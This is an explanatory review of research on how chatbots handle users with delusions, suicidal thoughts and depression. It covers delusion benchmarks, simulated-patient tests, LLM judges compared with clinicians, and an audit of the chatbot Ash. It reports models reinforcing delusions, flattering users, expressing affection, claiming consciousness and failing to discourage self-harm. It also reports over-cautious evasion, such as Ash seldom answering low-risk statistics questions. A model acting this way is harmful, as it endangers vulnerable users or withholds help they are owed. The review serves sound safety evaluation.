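The conversations also can't show when the failures begin, because the testers labelled each conversation as a whole. For the main benchmark, the team had asked three clinicians to judge the safety of individual replies, but the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance, and the team dropped the ratings. Any graph of risk rising turn by turn, including SIM-VAIL's, depends on judging individual replies, which clinicians can find very hard to do consistently.

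### Do newer models still go along with delusions?

Two studies from 2025 helped draw attention to these problems. One, by Jared Moore and others, is titled with its conclusion, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. For the other, *The Psychogenic Machine*, Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each. The simulated users developed romantic or grandiose delusions, or came to believe that ordinary events were messages meant for them. The models reinforced these beliefs to varying degrees, and more so when users only hinted at them.

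Researchers have followed up less on stigma. SIM-VAIL scores it but compares models mainly on overall concern, so its headline results don't show whether newer models express less of it. Several teams have repeated the tests of delusions. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) studied how conversation history affects replies to a user who believes reality is a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, they tested models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o and versions of Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

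Sterna and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. His odd experiences start mild and gradually develop into psychotic beliefs about technology, including the chatbot. Four psychology students rated the replies. The table covers 11 of the models, and the other four, all older Claude models, first raised the possibility of illness between days 21 and 26.

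| Model | First raised possible illness | First advised a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Day 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never |

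A warning can come too early. The researchers describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response as premature, because on day 3 the man had reported only mild experiences. Someone who feels labelled as ill may move to a more agreeable chatbot. GPT-5.1, by contrast, treated the man as unwell but presented itself as his helper and never suggested a break. The study can't show which approach would help a real person more, because the man's messages were the same whatever the chatbot wrote, and each model had only one conversation.

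The most realistic test, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), uses 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm, including delusions, from using chatbots. The researchers gave newer models each excerpt, ending with one of the user's messages, and scored the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user.

All the models reinforced delusions, flattered users, expressed closeness and facilitated harm less often than the chatbots in the original chats, but some were worse at discouraging self-harm and violence. Qwen3.5-9B discouraged them 5.0% of the time, compared with 25.0% in the original chats. The improvements were partly due to the researchers picking excerpts where the original replies were bad. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of those replies, showed less of the four behaviours when retested on the excerpts,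 so its new replies are a fairer baseline. They showed delusion-related behaviours 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or similar closeness in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok 4.20, without its reasoning mode, did so in 53.4%.

The study also separates conversation length from user pressure better than SIM-VAIL does, because the user's latest message stays the same while the history grows. With 350 more earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusion-related behaviour with a longer history. Bad replies in the history could explain some of this. When the team adjusted for them, another 100 messages still raised delusion-related behaviour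 by about 4 percentage points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

These results come from only 18 people. The history also contains another model's replies, so a newer model may be continuing a conversation it would never have got into on its own. But Moore and colleagues note that the test leaves out app features such as memory of past chats, which could make replies worse in real use.

The GPT-5 conversations in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) suggest why progress can be hard to judge. Raters noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious, while GPT-5 described itself as a machine and calmed some users. But one rater saw GPT-5 redirect a user and, by borrowing the user's vocabulary, reinforce the delusion in the same sentence.

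None of these tests measures what happens to a person's beliefs. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tried to do this with simulated users, whose delusional language increased during conversations with GPT-5, Llama 8B and Qwen 8B. But the simulated users were programs, which may be more or less easily led than people.

### A long list of harms, and few rates

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of harm, covering 119 papers found in searches up to November 2025. It lists 22 kinds of harm, from false information and dependence to distress when a chatbot suddenly shuts down. All 22 come from the 32 papers that discuss harm without collecting data. Privacy appears in 13 of those papers and sycophancy in nine, but these counts reflect what authors worry about rather than which harms are most common. The reviewers say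 it is unclear how often these harms occur or how badly they affect people.

The review's evidence is thinnest for psychosis, where six of seven papers are entirely theoretical. Of another 29 papers on chatbots as mental health support, 18 tested only the chatbots' answers, and a harmful answer may not hurt a user who ignores it. The review also left out research on benefits and did not grade the quality of studies, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

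There is more data on emotional dependence, from 36 papers. Users of companion chatbots describe cravings, withdrawal from other people and failed attempts to stop. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some of its users described something like grief after a death. But it is hard to say how common dependence is, because the questionnaires used to measure it often adapt questions about smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinical assessments. In one study, researchers used their own questionnaire and found mild to moderate dependence in 76% of 1,000 users. A strong bond with a chatbot can also be a good experience, so a high score does not necessarily indicate illness.

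Most of these studies surveyed people once and found that heavier or more dependent users were also lonelier, more anxious or more depressed. A single survey can't show whether lonely people turn to chatbots for company or people become lonelier because they spend their evenings with a chatbot.

Two studies in the review come closer to answering this question. One followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The other, a randomised trial with 981 people, found no significant effect from the type of chatbot use assigned, but people who chose to use chatbots more had worse outcomes. Both results suggest that distress leads to heavy use more than the reverse, at least over the periods studied. Neither study provides much evidence about rare conditions such as psychosis.

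### What can case reports show about cause?

"AI psychosis" is a media term, not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) defines it as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged chatbot use. It describes three common themes: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance in which the AI loves the user back.

People have long had delusions about new technology, such as that radios were listening to them or satellites were spying on them. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin told Scientific American, in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that today's technology, unlike earlier kinds, interacts with people and can reinforce their beliefs.

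A case report can show that someone's illness got worse over a long conversation with a chatbot. If it includes the chat records, it can also show what the chatbot wrote, whether it encouraged the person's belief, and whether the person had mentioned the belief first. That is enough to identify a fault developers should fix. But a case report can't show whether the person would have become as ill anyway, or how often such cases occur.

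Many of the known cases have had even less scrutiny. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles about 36 people, some of whom had died by suicide or become psychotic after using chatbots. The articles link these events to chatbot use by their timing, and few such reports are based on clinical records that anyone has systematically checked.

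Timing alone is weak evidence that a chatbot contributed to someone's psychosis, because so many people use chatbots. If 3 in 10,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, then among 100 million users of a chatbot, about 30,000 would do so even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have been using it heavily just before they became ill. Thirty-six press reports can't show whether the number of new cases among users is higher than expected.

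Illness could also cause the heavy use, in which case a long chat record would be a symptom. Diel and colleagues cite research showing that people in the early stages of psychosis often search online about their strange experiences, and some now ask a chatbot instead. A person with mania may talk to one all night because they can't sleep and their friends have gone to bed.

This is a good reason not to blame a chatbot in every case, but a chatbot could still make an existing illness worse. Someone may start using it because they are ill and then get worse because it agrees with them, or because they stay up later to talk to it. The risk would fall mainly on people who were already vulnerable, as it does in SIM-VAIL's simulations.

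Hudon and colleagues similarly argue that the reports don't establish AI as an independent cause of mental illness, but that psychiatrists should still ask patients how they use it, how attached they are to it and whether it has affected their beliefs. A psychiatrist could ask the man planning to resign whether he started sleeping less before or after the long chats began.

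## How well do simulated patients stand in for real ones?

Simulated patients can expose faults in a chatbot, but there is little evidence that a chatbot's results with them predict its results with real people. Clinicians usually find the simulated conversations plausible, but simulated patients often reveal more or less than their designers intended. In a large study of medical advice, they also got better results from the same chatbots than members of the public did. This affects much of the evidence on chatbots, since more than half of the studies in Johnson's review used vignettes or simulations.

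### From a single question to a patient

Tests range from one typed question to the treatment of a patient. More realistic tests generally cost more and put people at greater risk.

| Test | What happens | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | The chatbot answers one message | Everything the person would say before and after |
| Vignette | It assesses a short written case | The work of finding the facts, which the author has already selected |
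| Fixed script | It answers several messages written in advance | The effect of its replies on the user |
| Simulated user | A language model plays a patient and reacts | Real distress, and human habits of speech and silence |
| Actor | A person plays a patient | Real distress and real consequences |
| Volunteer | A member of the public uses the chatbot for a set task | Severe illness and urgency |
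| Patient | Someone with the illness uses it in a study | People the study excludes, and use with nobody watching |

A more realistic test isn't always better. A vignette is enough to test whether a model classifies acute psychosis as an emergency, and misunderstandings in a live conversation would only make the result harder to interpret.

Unlike a fixed script, a simulated patient can react, so the chatbot's mistakes and good questions affect what the patient says next. But the language model playing the patient has no illness, no reason to feel ashamed and nothing to lose by being honest. A human actor may not have the illness either, but knows from experience how people avoid questions.

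### Why researchers simulate patients at all

Simulation avoids putting people in danger, and researchers don't have to wait for a crisis. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that is right, researchers would have to follow about 67,000 users for a week, and search their private conversations, to observe 100 who show such signs.

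Simulation is also fast enough to keep up with companies that replace their models every few months. It is repeatable too, which makes comparisons fairer, because a simulated patient can start the same conversation afresh with each of nine chatbots and a real person can't. In SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues could return to the point where a conversation went wrong, change one message and run it again.

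### How the patients in VERA-MH turned out

VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, developed at the mental health company Spring Health. Language models play the patients and score the results. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked both the simulated patients and the scoring against clinicians' judgement.

Clinicians wrote ten patient profiles with details such as age, gender, ethnicity and symptoms. Each profile also had a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and a level of disclosure (low, moderate or high), which set how openly the patient would talk about that risk. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 each played all ten patients with each of three chatbots: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. This produced 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, and three clinicians read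 each one. The team left out of the patient ratings one clinician who had helped write the profiles and knew the intended levels.

Clinicians usually recognized the level of suicide risk that the simulated patients were meant to convey. They chose the same level as the patient's profile in 71.6% of 208 ratings, compared with the 25% expected from random guesses among four levels. Nearly all the mismatches were by one level, and in 53 of 59 the clinician saw less risk than the profile called for. Some patients meant to be in immediate danger therefore probably didn't seem to be, and a chatbot that responded calmly to them may have responded sensibly to the text it was given.

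Clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of disclosure much less often, in only 36.5% of 178 cases, barely more than the 33% expected from random guesses among three levels. Most mismatches were again by one level, but in 25 cases clinicians rated a patient meant to be guarded as very open, or the reverse.

Some of these mismatches may not be faults in the simulation. A reserved person can open up when someone asks a kind, direct question, so a simulated patient who disclosed more than intended may have been responding realistically to a good chatbot. But this can't explain the patients who disclosed less than intended, and they made up almost half of the mismatches.

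### Why hidden thoughts are hard to simulate

How openly simulated patients disclose suicidal thoughts matters most when they stand in for people who hide them, because chatbots generally handle hints worse than open statements. Suppose a chatbot recognises 95% of people who state their suicidal thoughts plainly but only 60% of those who hint at them. Researchers test it on 300 simulated patients told to hint, but 100 of them speak plainly. The chatbot recognises 95 of those 100 and 120 of the other 200, so the researchers would report a rate of 72% for guarded patients when the true figure is 60%.

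VERA-MH's scoring may also be less reliable for guarded patients. The LLM judge agreed with clinicians more closely when patients were very open or in imminent danger than when they disclosed less or were at lower risk, though these subgroups were small. A test could therefore include too few guarded patients and score them less accurately. Developers could partly fix this by having clinicians check how much each patient revealed, then grouping the results by that instead of by the patient's instructions.

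Clinicians found the simulated patients mostly realistic as people with mental health problems (median 4 out of 5) but only somewhat realistic in how they communicated (median 3 out of 5). Their main complaint was that the patients repeated themselves. Communication scores averaged 3.21 when Gemini 3 played the patient and 2.52 when Claude Opus 4.1 did. Bentley and colleagues have since given simulated patients a memory of what they have said, which seems to reduce the repetition, but these ratings apply to the earlier version.

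SIM-VAIL's simulated users did better, averaging 4.15 out of 5 for realism, and clinicians rated only 1% of exchanges as clearly artificial. But the clinicians rated individual exchanges, and repetition is easier to notice across a whole conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues also did not calibrate the simulated users against real patients, so their high realism score doesn't mean they are representative.

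### Patients built from health records

Basing simulated patients on real medical histories can also make them more realistic. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, used records from All of Us, a large US research programme, which included 58,446 people with major depression. They used patterns in these records to build 60 invented medical profiles, each with about eight facts such as diagnoses, drugs and procedures.

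The simulated patients also varied in how they talked. Three styles represented limited, functional and proficient health literacy, meaning the ability to understand and use health information. A patient with limited health literacy might mention a morning pill for their nerves, while a proficient one would give the name and dose of the antidepressant. Two other styles imitated the speech of people with depression or illness anxiety. Patients could also be cooperative, distracted or hostile.

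One study used 500 simulated conversations to test a chatbot that asks about a patient's history and recommends an antidepressant. The chatbot had to match each thing the patient mentioned to the right medical term. Its first choice was correct for 47.6% of facts from patients with limited health literacy, 69.6% with functional literacy and 81.9% with proficient literacy. Its recommendations also became less accurate as literacy fell. The medical profiles were the same in each group, so the gap, which an overall average would have hidden, came from how the patients expressed themselves.

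Human raters could usually tell which style a simulated patient was meant to have, so Shawon and colleagues seem to have controlled their patients' speech better than VERA-MH controlled disclosure. But a style can be easy to recognise because it is exaggerated. GPT-4.1 played the patients, so the limited-literacy group shows how GPT-4.1 imitates people with limited literacy, not necessarily how they talk. GPT-4.1 also ran the antidepressant chatbot, so the patients and the chatbot may have shared blind spots. About 10% of the medical facts that distracted patients mentioned were not in their profiles. The team has not yet compared its simulated patients with real ones.

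### Can a language model do the marking?

Most large simulations also use an LLM judge, since clinicians can't read tens of thousands of replies. Researchers usually check the judge by comparing how closely it agrees with clinicians to how closely clinicians agree with one another.

In DistressBench, Rein and colleagues had three clinicians judge whether replies met each criterion. Pairs of clinicians agreed 83.4% of the time on average, but they would have agreed about 54% of the time if each had ticked boxes at random at their usual rate. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It is calculated by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance (about 29 percentage points) by the most that was possible (about 46).

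Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. The clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a reply included a statement that it did not come from a clinician, more than on any other kind of criterion. Yet kappa was only 0.27, because about 95% of replies contained no such statement and chance alone would produce about 90% agreement.

SIM-VAIL used scores from 1 to 10, so Weilnhammer and colleagues report a correlation, r, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Between two clinicians, r was 0.41, so one clinician's scores accounted for only about 17% of the variation in another's. VERA-MH used Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. Shawon and colleagues used kappa, but to check whether simulated patients stated their medical facts correctly. Because the measures and tasks differ between rows of the table, figures are best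 compared within a row.

| Test | Two or more people | Judge and individual people | Judge and people's combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistressBench (kappa) | 0.640 | 0.732 | 0.821 |
| SIM-VAIL (r) | 0.41 | 0.49 | Not given |
| VERA-MH (alpha) | 0.77 | 0.76 (with the judge as an extra rater) | 0.81 |
| Shawon and colleagues (kappa) | 0.73 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.78 |

A judge can agree with clinicians more often than they agree with one another by applying the same standard more consistently. Suppose two clinicians share a standard but each departs from it by mistake in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, they agree in 82% of cases (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). A judge that always applies the standard agrees with each of them in 90%. DistressBench takes the majority verdict of three judges, which removes some of their individual mistakes.

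Combining the clinicians' verdicts also removes some of their mistakes, so comparing the judge with the combined verdict makes the judge look better than it is. In VERA-MH and in Shawon and colleagues' study, the judge did no better than another person when researchers compared it with individual raters.

### When clinicians disagree on principle

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against the explanation above, which assumes that clinicians share a standard and sometimes fail to apply it. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Their agreement was poor on all eight, from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations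 or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD.

The disagreement was consistent. Of the 170 replies that one psychiatrist gave 4 out of 5 for respecting the limits of AI, another gave 163 a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high mark required the chatbot to say that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their marks gives a 3, which neither thought was right. A judge trained to give that 3 would match the average well without applying either psychiatrist's standard.

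Clinicians agreed with each other much more in VERA-MH, probably in part because they used a form with 30 specific items instead of rating broad qualities. They also had training and feedback between batches, and all six worked for Spring Health. Bentley and colleagues, who also work for Spring Health and own shares in it, acknowledge that a shared workplace may have increased agreement. The result shows that clinicians can apply a shared rule consistently, but not that clinicians elsewhere would choose the same rule.

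DistressBench gives similar evidence that the wording of the question affects agreement between raters. Its clinicians agreed more on whether a reply gave suitable crisis resources (kappa 0.77), which a rater can largely check by looking for them, than on whether it recognised the user's distress (kappa 0.33), which takes more interpretation.

### What good average agreement can hide

A judge model can agree well with clinicians overall and still miss serious failures. In VERA-MH, the four judge models missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviour that most clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. When clinicians disagreed with one another, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst, because a single item on the form could determine the result.

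Subtle errors are even harder to detect. Shawon and colleagues tested their raters by replacing some medical terms with similar but wrong ones, such as prediabetes for diabetes. On these altered facts, agreement between the two human raters fell from 0.73 to 0.30, and agreement between the judge and the human raters from 0.78 to 0.24. Human reviewers might therefore also have missed the errors that the judge missed.

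LLM judges can also be too generous. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that their ratings of 1,000 conversations broadly followed those of human experts but were systematically higher. Adding more judges doesn't always help, because they may make the same mistakes. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, a single judge did slightly better than a jury. The human raters in that study were not specialists, so its results don't show how well the judge would match psychiatrists.

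Rankings seem more dependable than scores. Rein and colleagues rescored all 25 models with three different judges. The top five stayed in the same order and no model moved more than two places, but scores fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points. A buyer can therefore put some trust in DistressBench's finding that one model did much better than another, but a score of 71% depends partly on which judge gave it.

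### Gaps that better acting would not close

SIM-VAIL and DistressBench both tested models without the features that an app may add, so their scores don't show what an app's users would see, however realistic the simulated patients are. A low score is still a reason to check any app built on that model.

Fixed scripts have a different weakness, which is that the simulated patient can't react to the chatbot. Rein and colleagues wanted the prewritten messages in DistressBench to make sense whatever the chatbot replied, so they checked a sample of 18 conversations with four models and required at least 90% of the user's messages to be plausible. But even plausible messages stay the same whatever the chatbot does. If it calms the user down, the script still has them write the next distressed message, and if it offends them, they don't leave.

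Models also now do so well on some parts of these tests that their scores barely differ, a problem known as saturation. In DistressBench, for example, even the median model hardly ever blamed or lectured the user, so the best model could do little better. This is encouraging for the situations tested, but it doesn't show which model would do better in harder ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues add that developers may tune their models to a fixed set of questions, even unintentionally, so scores can rise without a matching improvement in real conversations. Rein and colleagues are keeping half of their 718 conversations private, partly for this reason.

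DistressBench is also only in English and is built around US crisis services. The US crisis number 988 won't help someone in Dublin, and a chatbot that does well in English may miss a Polish or Hindi expression for wanting to die. VERA-MH's ten patients don't include anyone under 18, another important group.

### What happened when people replaced the simulated users

None of these studies compared real and simulated patients on the same task. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) did so for general medicine. Between August and October 2024, the study gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of people with problems such as gallstones, pneumonia or bleeding around the brain. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms, name the conditions that might explain them and choose a response, from looking after themselves to calling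 an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

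People without a chatbot chose the right response about as often as those with one, and were better at naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts suggest why the models' knowledge often didn't reach people. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people, often missing it because people had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. People also often failed to pick the right condition from the two or so that a model typically suggested. The models' advice was inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

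Simulated users lost less of this knowledge, and their results hardly predicted people's. In scenarios where simulated users scored 10 percentage points higher on choosing the right response, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. The simulated users' answers also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right response either in all ten attempts or in none, while people's answers were much more mixed.

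### How far does this carry over to mental health?

The exact percentages don't carry over, because the scenarios concerned physical illness, the participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Current models have more knowledge and may respond with better questions, although Bean and colleagues point out that a better model could also widen the gap between its knowledge and what people get from it. Many people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health also want comfort or help getting through the evening, neither of which requires identifying a condition.

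The two points where information was lost probably carry over to mental healthcare. A person may leave out suicidal thoughts out of shame, or fail to mention a symptom of psychosis because they don't recognize it as one. Bean's participants left things out even though they had a written description and no reason to hide anything. Afterwards, the person may not contact the crisis service the chatbot suggests.

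The results for simulated users are the most relevant to VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL, and they most need to be repeated. Newer models may play patients more convincingly than those in Bean and colleagues' study. But the newer models in VERA-MH still had trouble withholding information, which suggests that they too might tell a chatbot things that a person would leave out.

### Finding faults before patients do

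Given these weaknesses, doing well with simulated patients is not enough reason to approve a chatbot, because real people may say things that nobody thought to simulate. Failures are stronger evidence. If a chatbot encourages a delusion in a plausible conversation, the developer has found a fault, regardless of how the simulated user's words were produced.

VERA-MH found a fault of this kind. GPT-4o, the judge in this analysis, rated half of the 90 conversations as potentially harmful because the chatbot had not established whether the person was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. On this point, GPT-4o was if anything slightly more lenient than the clinicians. Developers can act on such a finding without waiting for someone in danger to have the same conversation.

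The argument is weaker when simulated users behave in ways that few real people would. Developers might spend months on failures that rarely happen, or make a chatbot so cautious that it becomes less useful to everyone else. They may also keep correcting a chatbot against the same 30 simulated users until it handles those 30 well without improving with anyone else. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend testing with a wide range of real people before a chatbot is released to the public, starting with invented scenarios and moving towards more realistic conditions as the results allow.

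Shawon and colleagues' antidepressant chatbot shows how simulations and trials with real patients could work together. Patients often need 6 to 12 weeks to find out whether an antidepressant works, so a clinic might not notice for months that the chatbot served people with limited health literacy badly. The simulation revealed this problem beforehand and suggested a remedy, having the chatbot ask what a patient means by a vague phrase. The team now plans a real-world trial, which could show whether the 34-percentage-point gap between simulated patients with limited and proficient health literacy also appears among real ones.

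## What do records of real use show?

Records of real use show that a small share of people reveal suicidal thoughts to a chatbot in any one conversation or week, but that is still a great many people. In an audit of 20,000 conversations with the purpose-built chatbot Ash, it nearly always gave crisis resources in the conversations where clinicians found such thoughts. The records are weaker evidence of how many people in danger a chatbot misses, and they rarely show what people did after seeing a helpline number.

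### The audit of 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used random samples of 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which made Ash, and the company also supported a fifth researcher's work.

Ash had two separate safeguards. Its developers had trained the chatbot itself to recognise risk and give a crisis number. A classifier also read the user's messages, and when it confirmed a risk, the app showed a banner with crisis resources. The audit looked for conversations in which both safeguards had failed:

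1. An LLM judge read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-injury.
2. The team set aside flagged conversations that the classifier had also caught, because those users had seen the banner.
3. Two psychologists read the rest, and a third settled disagreements. They decided whether there was a risk and, if so, whether the chatbot had given crisis resources.

| Conversations | September | December | Total |
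|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Flags fell from 576 in September to 224 in December mostly because the rule changed. In September, one flag in four readings was enough, which gave the clinicians more false alarms than they could keep up with. In December, the judge had to flag a conversation at least three times. That rule would have produced 258 flags in September, and the audit would still have found all three failures.

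All three failures concerned self-injury. In one, the user typed an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no number. In the third, it calmed the user but didn't mention crisis resources. The user had received those resources a week earlier, and later wrote that the urge to self-harm had passed.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of them. Among the 80 conversations where the classifier had missed a risk, the chatbot failed in 3, or about 4%. The 4% rate is a better guide to how well the chatbot works as a backup.

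### No misses in six cases

The main audit could find failures only in conversations that the judge had flagged. To check the rest, clinicians read a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations, without knowing how the judge or the classifier had labelled them. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in all six.

Stamatis and colleagues give 0.5% as the upper limit on missed cases, because with no misses in 600 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 600. This limit is correct as a share of all conversations, but only about 1% of them involved a risk. A chatbot that never gave anyone a crisis number would therefore fail in only about 1% of conversations, and one within the 0.5% limit could still miss about half of the people at risk.

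An estimate of how often the chatbot misses someone at risk should be based on the six conversations, not the 600. If it missed 46% of such people, the chance of six proper responses in a row would be 0.54⁶, or about 2.5%. This makes 46% the upper limit of the usual 95% confidence interval for the miss rate.

The true rate is probably much lower, since the chatbot also gave resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases in the main audit. But the judge had found all 80, and because the judge and the chatbot are both language models, they may miss the same faint hints. Stamatis and colleagues estimate between 3 and 5.5 failures in all 20,000 conversations, after allowing for cases the judge may have missed. This assumes that the chatbot did as well in any missed cases as in the ones the judge found, which six conversations can't confirm.

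The random sample also suggests that the classifier missed many risky conversations. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involved a risk, the 80 that the classifier missed would be 40% of about 200. The true share could be as high as 2.2%, but even then the classifier would have missed almost a fifth. Without the chatbot's own training, many more users would have received no crisis number.

### How large a sample would settle it?

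To show that a chatbot misses fewer than 5% of people at risk, researchers would need about 60 conversations that involve a risk, with no misses. If 1% of conversations involve a risk, they would have to read about 6,000 chosen at random to find that many. To show that the chatbot misses fewer than 1%, they would need about 300 conversations that involve a risk, again with no misses, and would have to read about 30,000. At five minutes each, that would take about 2,500 hours.

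If they did find misses, they would need even more cases to measure the rate precisely. Three misses in 60 cases would give an estimate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

Researchers could save time by reading only the conversations flagged by any of several different detectors, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample can't be small, because if even 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations contained a hidden risk, a set of 20,000 would include about 20 of them, or roughly a tenth of all the people at risk. The sample should also include users who did not volunteer their data, although researchers would need a lawful way to read those conversations.

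### How the audit compares with test scores

Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash and six general-purpose models through four published test sets. Two were too easy to distinguish the models, which all scored close to 100%. In the third, Ash gave harmful replies to 6.2% of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, compared with 17.2% for DeepSeek V3, the next best, and 52% for GPT-5.1, the worst. When testers added a line of context to the request, Ash's rate of harmful replies about suicide and self-harm rose from 0.4% to 10%.

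The fourth test used the 30 questions about suicide from the RAND study. Ash answered directly 11% of the time, compared with 54% to 68% for three versions of GPT-5. It directly answered only 5% of the lowest-risk questions, most of which asked for statistics. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it gave a direct answer in only 25 of 100 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that a low rate of direct answers could reflect either good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

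A rate of 6.2% on a test is consistent with three failures in 20,000 conversations because the two figures measure different things. In the test, the model received provocative requests without the classifier or the banner. Real users had the whole product, and most did not set out to provoke it.

Real users also do things that test writers may not think of. One user had taught the chatbot Ash a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they felt to it. When the user wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the message, but Ash decoded it and gave crisis resources.

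The audit covered only Ash, so it doesn't show that Ash was safer in real use than ChatGPT or any other chatbot. It also covered only suicidal thoughts and self-injury, so poor handling of delusions or mania would not have affected the result.

The audit also did not record whether anyone used the crisis number. It counts a conversation as a success if the number appears, so the conversation with the user whose urge to self-harm passed counts as a failure. A company could learn more by asking users in their next conversation whether they had reached anyone, though those in most danger might not return.

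### Did Ash's users get better?

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, followed 305 US adults who used Ash between May and September 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Slingshot AI. Participants had responded to adverts on Meta and had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. The study excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts.

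Average depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell from 15.5 to 10.8 after six weeks and to 10.2 after ten. Anxiety scores on the GAD-7 fell from 13.1 to 9.4 over the ten weeks. The team reports an effect size of 0.93 for depression and notes that a meta-analysis of psychotherapy found a smaller one, 0.61. But the 0.93 comes from comparing users with themselves ten weeks earlier, while effect sizes for psychotherapy normally come from comparing treated patients with a control group.

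Some users would have improved without Ash, since people often seek help when they feel worst and this study accepted only those with high scores. More than a third of participants were also taking psychiatric medication, and about a quarter were seeing a therapist. The study included only users who completed at least one later questionnaire, so the average excludes anyone who gave up on Ash before then.

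In the trial of Limbic Care, depression scores in the workbook group fell by 2.8 points in six weeks. If a comparison group in the Ash study had improved by the same amount, only 1.9 points of the 4.7-point fall at six weeks could be attributed to Ash, an effect size of roughly 0.3. This is only an illustration, because the two studies recruited different people.

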